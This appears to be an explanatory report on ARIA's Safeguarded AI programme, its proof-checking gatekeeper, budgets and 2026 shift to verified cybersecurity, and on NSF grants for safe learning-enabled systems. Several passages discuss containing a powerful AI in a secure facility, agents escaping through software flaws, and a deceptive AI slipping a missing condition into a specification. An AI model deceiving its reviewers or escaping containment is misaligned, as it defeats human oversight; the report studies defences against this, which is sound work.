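The formula compares the two cases person by person, with the same weather, demand and equipment faults in both. Suppose the AI prevents a blackout that would have injured ten people, but injures one person who would otherwise have been safe. That counts as a violation, because the rule doesn't let an AI make up for harming one person by helping others. Many people would prefer a different rule, which is one reason Dalrymple wanted a process for collective deliberation.

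Next, a more powerful AI, possibly far beyond human ability, searches for a controller and for a proof certificate showing that the controller meets the specification. ARIA regarded this AI as unsafe to deploy directly and planned to confine it to a secure facility. In its April 2025 call for the machine-learning track, ARIA said the certificate should show that the solution is unique as well as correct. That would prevent the AI from choosing among acceptable solutions for reasons of its own.

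The gatekeeper then runs a formally verified proof checker. If the certificate fails, the checker returns an error message or a counterexample, a situation in which the controller would break the specification. Training continues with that situation included. If the certificate passes, the operator can install the controller, while the AI that found it stays in the facility.

It may be too hard to prove in advance that a large neural network is safe in every situation. Dalrymple's thesis therefore includes a method that checks each action just before the system takes it. The system starts in a state from which a simple backup controller can recover. Before each action, a fast verifier must show that the backup could very likely still recover afterwards. If the verifier cannot show this in time, the backup takes over, since the check on the previous action has already shown that it can probably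 bring the system to safety.

Network size is much less of a problem with this method, because the verifier checks one action and a simple backup instead of the whole network. But the small risks allowed at each check still add up, like the hourly limits for the water tank. The world model must also be fast enough to run in real time, which rules out very detailed ones.

### Why Dalrymple wanted a demonstration

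Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would eventually change how governments and companies develop AI. If they believed that safeguarded systems could deliver enough of AI's benefits soon enough, they might agree to use their most powerful AI only inside such systems.

He modelled this as a simple game whose outcome depends on how many years of research the safe route needs and how much profit it earns in the meantime compared with unrestricted AI. In the later revision of the thesis, if the research takes 25 years or more, the result is deadlock, because the players do not want to cooperate at all. If it takes between about 14 and 25 years, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each player gains by defecting. If it takes less time, they face a stag hunt, in which it is rational for each player to cooperate if it expects the others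 to.

Dalrymple put the current perception at 30 years and 3% of the profits of unrestricted AI. He thought a successful programme could move it to 13 years and 6%, just enough to make the game a stag hunt. These numbers are his assumptions, and a small change in them would return the players to a prisoner's dilemma. The game still explains why he cared so much about economic value, since a proof of safety for a toy system would not have persuaded anyone to give up a profitable alternative.

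### What each track was to deliver

The tooling track, which ARIA first called scaffolding, was to produce a language for world models and specifications, software to store them and check certificates, and interfaces for non-mathematicians. Models from different fields had to fit together, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model, for example, would change electricity demand in a grid model. ARIA therefore funded many specialists in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures combine. Together, the theorists are meant to produce a single document, about as long as a dissertation, that defines the languages.

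The machine-learning track was to train AI systems to build world models, reason about them, find certificates and produce controllers. It would be tested in a simulation of an important complex system, where a controller with proven limits on its risk had to perform better than uncertified ones and cope better with adverse events.

Dalrymple loosened the requirements for this track in the revised thesis. He now accepted risk estimates that become accurate only as computing time grows, provided the system also searches for worst cases. The weakest method he allowed is at level 7 on the scale in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", just below the level he and his co-authors had called a strong guarantee. The change made the track more feasible, but it also allowed the programme to meet its goals without a proof.

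Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, joined the programme as scientific director in August 2024. He co-wrote "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", and Dalrymple's thesis had cited him on the danger of "rogue AIs". Teams that missed the first deadline for the machine-learning track could still discuss their plans with him and the rest of the programme team. The looser requirements may reflect his influence, since his research included neural networks that estimate probabilities of harm.

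The applications track was to put a safeguarded system into practical use by 2028, which ARIA called a stretch goal. ARIA wanted problems that scientists already understand and can predict, and that are difficult mainly because they have many parts. It also required an existing method to compare against and a potential value of billions of pounds. These conditions favour power grids and delivery networks over the biological and social problems that skeptics consider hardest, so even a success would have provided little evidence about those.

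ARIA also set different ownership rules for different teams. Tooling teams must publish their software under open licences, partly so that rivals can one day check certificates from each other's AI systems, while applications teams can own what they build. Dalrymple wanted the machine-learning work kept secret because a method for making AI reliably meet any specification would also work for a harmful one.

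### The original budget

ARIA announced the money for each part of the programme when it called for proposals. Most of the figures below come from its calls for work on applications, on backend software and interfaces, and on machine learning. Innovate UK Business Connect, a network that advertises research funding, published the figures for theory and for sociotechnical work, which covers how society should set specifications and govern the systems. All the figures are sums offered, and the amounts ARIA awarded may differ.

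| Part of the programme | Sum on offer | Awards expected | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooling: theory | Up to £3.5m | 10–16 | First year only |
| Tooling: backend software and interfaces | £14.2m | 3–6 | 27–30 months |
| Tooling: sociotechnical work | £3.4m | 2–6 | Up to 18 months |
| Machine learning: planning grants | £1m | Up to 5 | 3.5 months |
| Machine learning: main award | £18m | 1 | 2026–2027 |
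| Applications: pilots | £5.4m | About 10 | 12–15 months |
| Applications: full products | £8.4m | 2–4 | After the pilots |

ARIA gave the sum for full products as £8.4m in the summary of its call and £8.2m later in the document. With the higher figure, the offers add up to £53.9m: £21.1m for tooling, £19m for machine learning and £13.8m for applications. That leaves about £5m of the £59m. ARIA still had to pay for theory after the first year and for a second phase of sociotechnical work. Another year of theory at the same rate would cost £3.5m.

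ARIA lists 22 theory projects, more than the 10 to 16 it expected. If it kept to £3.5m for the first year, the average project received about £159,000, compared with £219,000 to £350,000 under the original plan. Project leaders include professors at Oxford and Edinburgh, two independent researchers and staff of small nonprofits. Funding many small projects made sense when nobody knew which mathematics would work. It also made the results harder to combine, and Dalrymple planned to judge the theorists largely by how much they built on each other's work.

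ARIA split the sociotechnical funding among six teams, the most it had planned for. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick, for example, studies how to combine people's conflicting preferences about safety. The Institute for Law & AI works on AI systems that follow the law. These teams address the question of who chooses the specification, which can't be settled by checking a proof.

### One award of £18m

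ARIA planned to give almost a third of the £59m to a single organisation through its main machine-learning award. The June 2025 call for applications was open to new founding teams as well as established institutions, so the recipient might not have existed yet.

The organisation had to be a non-profit based in the UK. ARIA ruled out companies and universities as direct hosts because it did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. They could set up an affiliated non-profit, but it needed its own board and legal structure. The board's sole mission would be to ensure decisions about developing and releasing the technology served humanity. Applicants also had to explain how they would stop the organisation's inventions from passing to a successor or spin-off with other aims.

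Applications could include up to 10 pages on the technical questions and up to 40 on the organisational ones. Applicants also needed commitments of at least £3.6m from other funders, equal to 20% of ARIA's award, although ARIA usually pays the full cost of a project. This requirement helped the organisation start to become independent of ARIA, but it also meant that a good technical team could miss out on the award because it lacked outside funding.

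ARIA offered up to five teams a share of £1m to prepare proposals, enough for each to have one or two people working for three and a half months. It warned that it might not fund any of the proposals if none was convincing. ARIA later cancelled the award.

The rest of the programme depended heavily on this organisation. It was to approve the requirements for the backend and interfaces by May 2026 and take over maintenance of the finished code in August or September 2027. Applications teams were due to deliver working products or pilots by the end of 2027, which left them about four months with the complete tools. They could have used prototypes earlier, but the schedule had little room for delay even if every track succeeded.

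### A theory project: supermartingale certificates

Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham leads "Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic", one of the 22 theory projects. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value, such as the money of a gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games. It plays roughly the same role for systems with random behaviour as a Lyapunov function does for predictable ones.

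To certify that a system is unlikely to fail, an engineer looks for a function V that gives a number to every state and meets three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every state that counts as failure.
- From every other state, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than its value now.

The probability that the system ever fails is then at most the value of V in the starting state. Since V does not rise on average, its expected value at any later time is no higher than its starting value. If the system has failed by then with probability p, and V keeps the value it had at the moment of failure, those cases alone contribute at least p to the average, so p cannot exceed the starting value.

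For example, suppose a power station fails and pushes a grid's frequency three steps from normal. Each second, the controller brings the frequency one step closer to normal with probability 2/3, and random demand pushes it one step further away with probability 1/3. The disturbance ends if the frequency returns to normal, but the grid shuts down if the frequency gets ten steps from normal.

Let V = 2ᵏ⁻¹⁰, where k is the number of steps from normal. V is 1 at the shutdown point and 1/128 at the start. One second later, V is 1/256 with probability 2/3 or 1/64 with probability 1/3, so its average is still 1/128. The same calculation works at every step, so the chance of a shutdown is at most 1/128, or about 0.78%. The exact chance is 7/1,023, or about 0.68%, so the certificate's bound is only slightly too high.

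As with Lyapunov functions, a trained neural network can serve as V. A real grid has too many possible states to check one at a time, so a verifier divides them into regions and checks the conditions on each region. In the example, if the controller brought the frequency back with probability 0.6 instead of the assumed 2/3, V would rise on average and the proof would fail.

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what happens over time, such as "the grid never shuts down." An operator also wants to know that the frequency will return to normal after every disturbance. Proving that something eventually happens requires a quantity that falls by some minimum amount on average. Here the distance from normal falls by an average of a third of a step per second, so a disturbance that starts three steps away ends within nine seconds on average, either at normal or in a shutdown.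 Giacobbe's project concerns certificates for this wider range of requirements.

ARIA's list doesn't include the size of Giacobbe's award or any results. He also helps lead one of the sociotechnical projects, on verifying an AI system's safety while preserving privacy. Dalrymple's thesis suggests that such work could let organisations that distrust each other confirm that a system meets its specification without seeing its confidential details.

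### An application: supply chains for medicines

SAILS (Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management) is a research project on how AI could make medicine supplies more reliable. Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan, the chief executive and chief technology officer of the start-up HASH, lead the project.

Supply chains fit ARIA's conditions well. Planners already understand how orders, stock and deliveries affect each other, and they have methods that a new system would have to beat. Supply chains also range from one warehouse to an international network, so researchers can start with a small version. In its call for applications, ARIA suggested basing specifications for medicines on public health, not profit. A system that maximises profit might let a cheap medicine run out if storing more of it costs more than the lost sales. A specification based on health could instead limit the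 probability that any hospital runs out.

According to ARIA's programme page, the team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains. The team has also built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and has identified and validated what it considers the most promising uses of Safeguarded AI. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test products.

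These results match ARIA's aims for the pilots, which were to write models and specifications by hand and find out what customers need. They give some evidence that people can model such a system, though ARIA has published no figures on how well the models predict real shortages. ARIA also hasn't reported a certified controller or any reduction in costs or delivery times. Those were goals for the second phase, which ARIA cancelled for physical applications like this one.

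## How ARIA changed the programme in 2025 and 2026

On 28 November 2025 ARIA announced that it had stopped the selection for its £18m machine-learning award, shortly before applications closed. Over the next six months it dropped its planned products for physical systems, appointed a new director and published a new thesis. The programme still aims to produce machine-checked proofs, but it now applies them mainly to security-critical software.

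### From a cancelled award to a new thesis

In the ARIA interview explaining the decision, Dalrymple said he had told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select no team. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised this was possible, but quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved it in a call.

ARIA had already paid for planning grants, and the cancellation also left no organisation to take over maintenance of the finished tools. In her 2026 thesis, Ammann lists their long-term maintenance among the programme's open questions.

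Early in 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second phase of the applications track, which was meant to develop full products for physical systems. It let the existing pilots run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress. It decided to focus new applications on cybersecurity.

By the end of April Ammann had replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple had become the programme's technical advisor. Ammann had helped to run the programme since before it began. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as a normal result of fixed terms, since directors usually serve three years and Dalrymple had served almost that long. He had already proposed the move towards software security in the November interview, so the change of director did not cause it.

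Ammann moved the £18m to the tooling track in the thesis published in May 2026. By then tooling was fully funded, while ARIA still had money to allocate for applications. It is unclear how this fits within the original £59m. Cancelling the physical products freed up to £8.4m, and ARIA's original calls had left about £5m unassigned. Together that makes up to about £13.5m, but the cybersecurity call that opened in May offered £20m. ARIA may have awarded less than it offered in earlier calls, used part of the £18m, or added money from outside the £59m. The thesis does not include a breakdown.

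### Why ARIA changed course

Dalrymple stopped the machine-learning award because he expected general-purpose AI models to gain many of the necessary skills soon without it. He cited measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and said that each of the last four or five leading models had exceeded his expectations, which is better evidence than one surprising model. But the METR chart he used covered software research and development, whereas the award was for AI that could model complex physical systems and find certificates for their controllers. Progress in software makes progress on those tasks more likely but does not guarantee it.

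Later results support Dalrymple's forecast for software. Ammann describes how the team at the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. She gives no comparable example for a power grid, and ARIA cancelled the phase of the programme most likely to produce one.

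The award would also have put the technology under a non-profit board, as ARIA wanted. If commercial models do the work instead, the companies that own them decide who can use them. Dalrymple, who had wanted to keep the machine-learning work secret, now hopes AI companies will train their models with ARIA's open-source tools, because models that are better at proofs would make the tools more valuable. This could speed up the programme, but public money may then help AI companies make their models more capable.

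In the thesis, Ammann added that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA exists to take risks, so poor odds alone need not have ended the original plan. Timing was a bigger problem, because faster AI progress leaves governments and companies less time to see a demonstration and negotiate. Ammann's judgement may well be right, but ARIA has published little evidence for it. She cites no failed negotiation or change in any government's position, and the November interview she refers readers to does not mention international agreement.

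Another reason ARIA gave for dropping the physical products was that AI progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can serve harmful purposes as well as useful ones. The applications track was meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer such AI to customers. A company would provide only outputs that had passed the gatekeeper, instead of a general chat service. The demonstration might persuade a company that had not yet released a dangerous model to take this approach, but the approach would do much less good once anyone could use a similar model directly.

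The argument makes sense, but ARIA did not name the models it meant or define "openly available". The definition matters because a company can still put a gatekeeper in front of a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

ARIA's May 2026 call for proposals gave examples of what recent models can do. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them rated high-severity. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. These examples show that AI can help attackers, but they don't show how many people have access to the most dangerous models.

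A grid operator could benefit from a certified controller even if dangerous AI were freely available, so none of this explains why ARIA chose cybersecurity over power grids. Dalrymple said the programme needed results sooner, and that researchers in information technology find out much faster whether something works. He also pointed out that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now send data over the internet that once travelled through dedicated wires. His leading idea at the time was a formally verified firewall to protect these connections.

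### Tools for AI agents and their reviewers

Ammann wants the new tools to close the gap between how fast AI can write software and how fast anyone can verify it. She cites MirrorCode, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.6 recreated a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. Verifying the 9,300 lines of the seL4 operating-system core took about 27 person-years. At that rate, verifying the toolkit would take about 46 person-years, though this is only a rough comparison because the two programs are very different.

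Part of Ammann's solution is a database for proofs, designed for AI agents instead of people. It would store programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects rather than text files, so an agent could, for example, find every theorem that depends on a certain assumption. Each agent would work on its own copy, letting many agents try different proofs at once. The database would record failed attempts as well as successful ones.

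The database would accept a theorem only if it came with a valid proof. Ordinary databases enforce simpler rules, such as rejecting a withdrawal that would take a bank account below zero. When an agent added a new fact, the database would check only what the addition affected.

Suppose one agent working on the water tank changes the valve's assumed closing time from five seconds to eight while another finishes a proof that depends on the valve closing within five. If the changes are on different lines, version-control software for text will combine them without a warning. Ammann's database should detect the conflict and identify the broken condition.

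Ammann compares the most ambitious version of this work to the relational model that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970, which became the basis for SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Proof assistants, distributed databases and version control are mature technologies, but she describes combining them around AI agents as a bet.

As agents produce more proofs, people will have to review more specifications and assumptions. ARIA is funding tools that direct reviewers to the most important decisions and show where each one came from. Ammann hopes these tools will let a small team supervise a much larger group of agents. Reviewing may be the hardest part of the plan, because faster proof search does not help people read faster. If agents wrote 100 specifications a day and each took an hour to review, thirteen people would have to review full-time. The tools will need to reduce that time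 considerably without causing reviewers to miss mistakes.

### HACMS as a precedent

ARIA's main evidence that verified software can withstand real attacks comes from DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. ARIA had chosen her before Dalrymple proposed the firewall, but the available documents don't show whether she influenced the new direction.

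The verified software included flight controls for the manned helicopter. Ammann writes that expert red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, could not break the software.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) discusses two pieces of software that show what verification had made possible. One is the seL4 operating-system core, whose designers proved that it does exactly what its specification requires. The proof rules out buffer overflows, for example, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, sometimes allowing an attacker to take control. It also guarantees that one program cannot read or alter another's data without permission.

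The other is CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into assembly language, which is close to the instructions a processor runs. It comes with a proof that the translated program behaves the same way as the original. Without such a proof, a compiler bug could introduce a vulnerability into a correct program.

Fisher and colleagues attribute this progress to faster processors, greater automation, and the decision to develop code and proofs together instead of verifying existing software. ARIA's cybersecurity call reflects the last of these. For critical infrastructure, ARIA favours new components that operators can add to old systems without redesigning them.

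HACMS is good evidence that verified components can resist skilled attackers, since a red team can target a proof's assumptions as well as the code. But it does not show that verification can come to take little labour. CompCert alone required six person-years of work and about 100,000 lines of proof in Coq, another proof assistant. Ammann acknowledges that formal methods have remained a specialist's tool.

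### Security software under attack

In the call, ARIA argues that defenders could gain a lasting advantage in "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work only by sending data to a computer. Such an attack makes software do something its designers did not intend, so a proof that the software can never do this would rule the attack out. ARIA excludes phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, such as information leaked through a device's power use, from this category.

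ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, which it puts at £5 trillion a year globally in 2020. That share is £1.5–2 trillion. But this figure covers the losses from all pure cyber attacks, so it gives little indication of what a £20m call could achieve.

The call offered about £2.5–3.5m each to three to six "blue teams", which build and verify software, and £2–3m to one red team. Work proceeds in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building and verifying a component. The red team can watch during this time, and then has a week to attack the component. In the final week, the blue team studies the results and agrees a new target with ARIA.

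At most eight cycles can fit between September 2026 and the end of the programme in November 2027. ARIA expects each team to have two to four people and spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Eight cycles at that rate would cost £1.6m, about half of a typical award.

One suggested target is software that manages a private network built on WireGuard, a system for encrypted connections. When a company cancels a stolen laptop's access, the software must stop the laptop from reaching the other machines, even if some of them still have old settings. The specification would require that each device can discover or reach only the machines it is authorised to use, and that this remains true whenever the company adds a device, changes a key or withdraws permission.

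ARIA would let the team assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that the system for issuing identities is trustworthy. If that system gave an attacker a valid identity, the attacker could get in even if the proof were correct. The red team exists partly to find such weaknesses. Blue teams own the software they build, but they must publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can look for gaps.

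Applications for the first round closed on 1 July 2026. ARIA chose eight projects and awarded them £22m, £2m more than it had offered. Its programme page describes the projects as a group and does not name the teams. ARIA had expected the red team to work with three to five blue teams at once, so the red team may now have to attack more systems in the same week.

Innovate UK Business Connect advertised another round for blue teams, with a deadline of 31 October and decisions due on 30 November 2026. Contracts can take another four weeks, which would leave new teams about eleven months to work. ARIA expects to fund only a small number of projects this way and may fund none in a given round. In the thesis, Ammann leaves open whether ARIA will call for applications again in 2027.

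### What remains of the aim to make AI itself safe

Under Dalrymple's original plan, the most capable AI would stay in a secure facility and the public would receive only its certified outputs. The new plan leaves companies free to deploy their models as they choose, and aims to make society harder to harm. In the November interview, ARIA said that its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged. It has kept the idea that people should trust a checked proof instead of the AI that produced it, but it no longer expects to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper, which was central to the original vision.

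Some of the new work still addresses risks from AI directly. The eight projects include work on containing AI agents, and the call invited proposals to protect the systems that run AI models from tampering or theft. A verified barrier could prevent an agent from escaping through a software flaw, whatever it was trying to do, but would not stop the agent from misusing access people had deliberately given it.

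In August 2026 ARIA listed 15 of its 22 theory projects as active and seven as closed. The closed projects included Vanessa Kosoy's "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety" and Stefano Gogioso's work on verifying neural networks. Alessandro Abate's project at Oxford on certifying AI agents was still active. ARIA does not say whether the closed projects finished as planned or stopped early, so the list is weak evidence that it is retreating from AI safety.

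ARIA answers that people can use AI to produce proofs without trusting it, because the kernel checks them. But ARIA also wants agents to help write specifications and world models. A deceptive AI could leave out an important condition, like the missing clause in the sorting example, and a human reviewer would have to notice.

Ammann accepts that how much AI can help people still depends on how reliable it is and how well aligned it is, meaning how far it acts as people intend. She leaves open whether the programme should assume leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. Safeguarded AI will monitor how well alignment methods keep working as models become more capable. ARIA supports research on those methods separately, through the Alignment Project.

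## Open Philanthropy's grants for research on safety guarantees

Open Philanthropy's largest known grant specifically for safety guarantees also went through a government agency, the US National Science Foundation (NSF). In April 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $5m for the NSF to pass on to projects "aimed at finding ways to guarantee the safety of machine learning systems". This counts as direct funding because Open Philanthropy made the grant as part of its work on risks from advanced AI.

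The money went to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme that NSF ran with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. A learning-enabled system is one with machine-learning components, such as a self-driving car that uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians. NSF planned to award $20m over two years, according to its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). If the whole $5m counted towards that sum, Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of it.

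NSF managed the peer review and chose the winners. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the review and read the proposals and the unsigned assessments, but their employees could not take part in any application. NSF also agreed to share with both organizations information from the teams' progress reports.

### What applicants had to show

NSF required four sections in every proposal and returned any proposal without all four unread. Suppose a team wanted to make a warehouse robot safe around people:

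- **Components.** The team would describe the parts that learn, such as a network that estimates distances from camera images, and explain why they suit the job.
- **Rationale.** It would state in plain language what safety means for the whole robot, for example that it never hits anyone. An accurate camera would not be enough.
- **Safety plan.** It would list the conditions under which the robot is safe, such as a dry floor and working lights, and explain how to establish how far the safety property holds.
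- **Validation.** It would test the method rigorously in simulations, prototypes and real systems.

These sections largely overlap with the specification, world model and verifier that Dalrymple and colleagues described a year later. But NSF accepted safety claims based on either experiments or mathematics, provided the claims were precise and the evidence was rigorous.

NSF offered up to $800,000 over three years for foundation projects and up to $1.5m over four years for synergy projects, which had to include experiments on a real system. It expected to make at most five foundation and four synergy awards in each of two rounds. Nine awards of the maximum size would cost $10m (5 × $0.8m + 4 × $1.5m), which was the budget for each round. Unlike ARIA, which made an £18m machine-learning award, NSF divided its money among many university teams and prohibited applicants from offering contributions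 of their own.

The call covered some problems that worry AI safety researchers in particular, such as a system "competently achieving unintended objectives". It also invited work on inspecting a network's internal logic to find behaviour that ordinary testing would miss. NSF excluded research on protecting systems against adversaries, so a team could meet its standards without helping to stop the attackers who matter most in ARIA's new cybersecurity work. NSF also excluded projects that would improve safety only as a by-product of better accuracy.

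### Why NSF did not require proofs for every input

NSF warned that verifying the safety of learned components for all possible inputs "may be difficult, if not impossible". Even at 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades of grey per pixel, there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, a number with 1,889 digits. A verifier can check whole ranges of images at once, but its bounds may then become too loose to be useful.

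Many safety properties are also hard to prove because they depend on what an image means. An engineer would like to prove that a car brakes whenever its camera shows a pedestrian, but nobody has a formula for exactly which images show one. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting of the funded researchers and others, lists this problem alongside the size of networks as a limit on formal verification. Researchers can more easily prove that a network's answer stays the same when each pixel changes only slightly. But the workshop's participants pointed out that the changes a car meets in practice come from rain, fog or people altering the scene.

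NSF therefore accepted guarantees based on systematically generated data from realistic but suitably pessimistic environments. It also wanted teams to monitor deployed systems for unforeseen dangers.

Conformal prediction, which the title of one funded project refers to, is one way to get a guarantee from data. Suppose the warehouse robot's network estimates the distance to the nearest person. Engineers compare 99 of its estimates with the true distances and sort the errors from smallest to largest. Say the 95th error is 12 centimetres. If the next estimate is made under the same conditions as the first 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being no more than 12 centimetres. The robot can subtract 12 centimetres from each estimate before deciding how close to go.

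This works for any network, however large, because the engineers need only its outputs. But a 95% guarantee is weak for a robot that takes ten measurements a second, since an error above 12 centimetres could occur about once every two seconds. To bound the error with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the engineers would need at least 999,999 measurements. The guarantee also holds only while conditions stay the same, so it would no longer apply if someone spilled water on the floor and the reflections confused the camera.

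The workshop's participants noted both weaknesses and added that such guarantees are hard to combine with conventional proofs about the rest of a system's software. A proof that the robot always stops when its network detects an obstacle doesn't help much if nobody knows how often the network will miss one.

### The first 11 projects

NSF (2023) announced the first awards on 31 October. It gave $10.9m to 11 projects, about $990,000 each on average. The table is based on NSF's short descriptions of the projects, and the last column gives the main kind of safety evidence each description suggests.

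| Institutions | What the researchers planned to work on | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State | Reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, with safety guarantees | Guarantee |
| Pennsylvania | Reinforcement learning for systems that rely on cameras and other sensors, using conformal methods | Guarantee |
| Harvard | Theoretical assurance that generative AI will keep to its intended behaviour | Guarantee |
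| Illinois and South Carolina | Autonomous systems that adapt to unexpected changes and unknown obstacles | Guarantee |
| Nebraska–Lincoln and Augusta | Safety assessment of autonomous systems in uncertain environments | Verification |
| UCLA and Illinois | Safety constraints on AI that generates sequences | Verification |
| Wisconsin–Madison | Algorithms that notice data unlike their training data | Monitoring |
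| Princeton | A supervisor that watches robots and intervenes when necessary | Monitoring |
| Pennsylvania and UC Berkeley | Robots whose surprises in use improve their next design | Monitoring |
| Virginia Tech and UC Berkeley | Power systems during rare or unexpected events | Stress testing |
| Virginia | Rare but realistic traffic that makes self-driving software fail | Stress testing |

Only about half the projects mainly concern guarantees or verification, so counting the whole $5m as direct funding for such work overstates the amount. Most of the projects deal with vehicles, robots or power systems. The Harvard and UCLA projects are the clearest exceptions.

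The project at Illinois and South Carolina, "Guaranteed Tubes for Safe Learning across Autonomy Architectures", is among the closest to ARIA's original plan. A tube is a region around a planned path that a system provably stays inside. Suppose a drone corrects half of any deviation from its path each second, while wind pushes it off by at most 10 centimetres. If it is within 20 centimetres of the path now, it will be within 0.5 × 20 + 10 = 20 centimetres a second later, and the same argument applies to every second after that. If stronger gusts can push the drone 30 centimetres, the tube must extend 60 centimetres from the path.

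The researchers call their design "Data-enabled Simplex". In a traditional Simplex design, a simple controller takes over when a more capable one might leave the safe region, much as the backup controller does in Dalrymple's thesis. Tucker, writing for the University of Illinois, reports that Naira Hovakimyan leads the project.

### A robot that learns from slipping

Nikolai Matni and George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania wanted to connect a robot's design with what happens after its release, a plan that Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, describes as a loop.

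During design, the researchers prepare the robot for problems they can foresee. They vary its training environments at random, or search for the worst conditions they expect and train it to cope with those. Once in use, the robot has to recognise situations outside its training and adapt to them. It also records them so that the researchers can include them in the next version.

Matni expected some data to be far more useful for safety than other data. A four-legged robot learns little about slipping from walking on dry, flat ground. If one step in a thousand lands on a wet patch, 10,000 recorded steps will include about ten useful examples. The team hoped to develop a mathematical theory of which data matter most and how much of it a robot needs. They planned to test the work on a four-legged robot in a search-and-rescue scenario with unpredictable terrain and weather.

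When a robot encounters something new, it has to balance staying safe against learning more. "I'm okay with losing a few robots," Matni told Mallon, provided that the robots eventually succeed. This is a sensible way to improve machines that engineers can replace, but it would be a bad way to learn about failures in a national power grid and useless for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

### Measuring a language model's inconsistency

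In the second round, NSF awarded $800,000 to Han Zhao and Tong Zhang of the University of Illinois for work on large language models. Adams (2024) reports in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* that they planned to measure three aspects of safety: whether a model responds properly to unfamiliar situations and rare events, gives logically consistent answers in similar contexts, and serves its users' aims without misleading them.

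People judge many of these things by reading a model's answers, which is slow, and readers may disagree. Zhao and Zhang proposed measures based on optimal transport that a computer can calculate from the model's output. Optimal transport finds the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into another, like moving a pile of sand into a different shape.

For example, suppose someone repeatedly asks a model whether two medicines are safe together. The model answers yes 90% of the time, but only 60% of the time when the person rewords the question. If the distance between a yes and a no is 1, the distance between the two sets of answers is 0.3, because 30% of the answers would have to change to turn the first set into the second. For a question about doses, the distance from 500 milligrams to 510 could be very small and the distance to 5,000 much larger. The score would then reflect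 how serious an inconsistency is.

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time would have a perfect consistency score. Zhao and Zhang therefore also planned to compare answers with documents retrieved from the internet, which helps only if the documents are right. They could use the results to retrain open models or improve the instructions given to closed ones. Although the project's title uses the word "certifying", the researchers described their goal as reducing the probability of unsafe answers. That could be very useful, but it is weaker than proving that the probability stays below a limit.

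These accounts of the two projects describe plans, not results. Some of the first projects are only now ending. For example, according to Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, NSF's $270,913 award for Augusta's part of its project with Nebraska–Lincoln runs until 30 November 2026. The researchers planned to test their methods on small self-driving cars and a simulator.

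### Later awards and the 2025 workshop

If NSF kept to its original budget, it had about $9.1m left for the second round. CPS-VO, a website for researchers on computer-controlled physical systems, lists two more awards that began in October 2024 and run for three years. Tianyi Zhang at Purdue University is developing ways to test and repair self-driving software in near-collisions. Kyriakos Vamvoudakis at Georgia Tech is combining learning methods that use an explicit model of the system with methods that don't. The programme had only two proposal deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024, and NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page now marks it as archived.

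Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania organised the workshop in February 2025. Most of the funded researchers came from formal methods, control theory or work on computer-controlled machines, so the organisers also invited specialists in language models and machine learning theory. This suggests NSF had reached engineers who knew how to write precise safety requirements, but fewer of the people who build the AI systems that most worry Open Philanthropy.

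The workshop's participants found formally bounding a network's behaviour attractive, but said that strong bounds for large language models are hard to achieve in practice. Some feared that allowing for exaggerated worst cases could make systems so cautious that they become less safe. For example, a car that brakes for every shadow could cause a rear-end collision. Participants also saw promise in using AI models to suggest requirements and produce proofs, which ARIA has since put at the centre of its programme.

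They also gave an economic argument for public funding. Companies find it hard to make money from safety, so they give it a lower priority and leave more of the work to academics and government agencies. The same argument could justify philanthropic funding.

### Grants that may help indirectly

Open Philanthropy recommended a $309,441 grant to the US National Academies for research on machine learning in safety-critical environments. The subject is related to safety guarantees because it includes aircraft, medical devices and other machines for which engineers may need them, but the grant's stated purpose does not mention guarantees or proofs.

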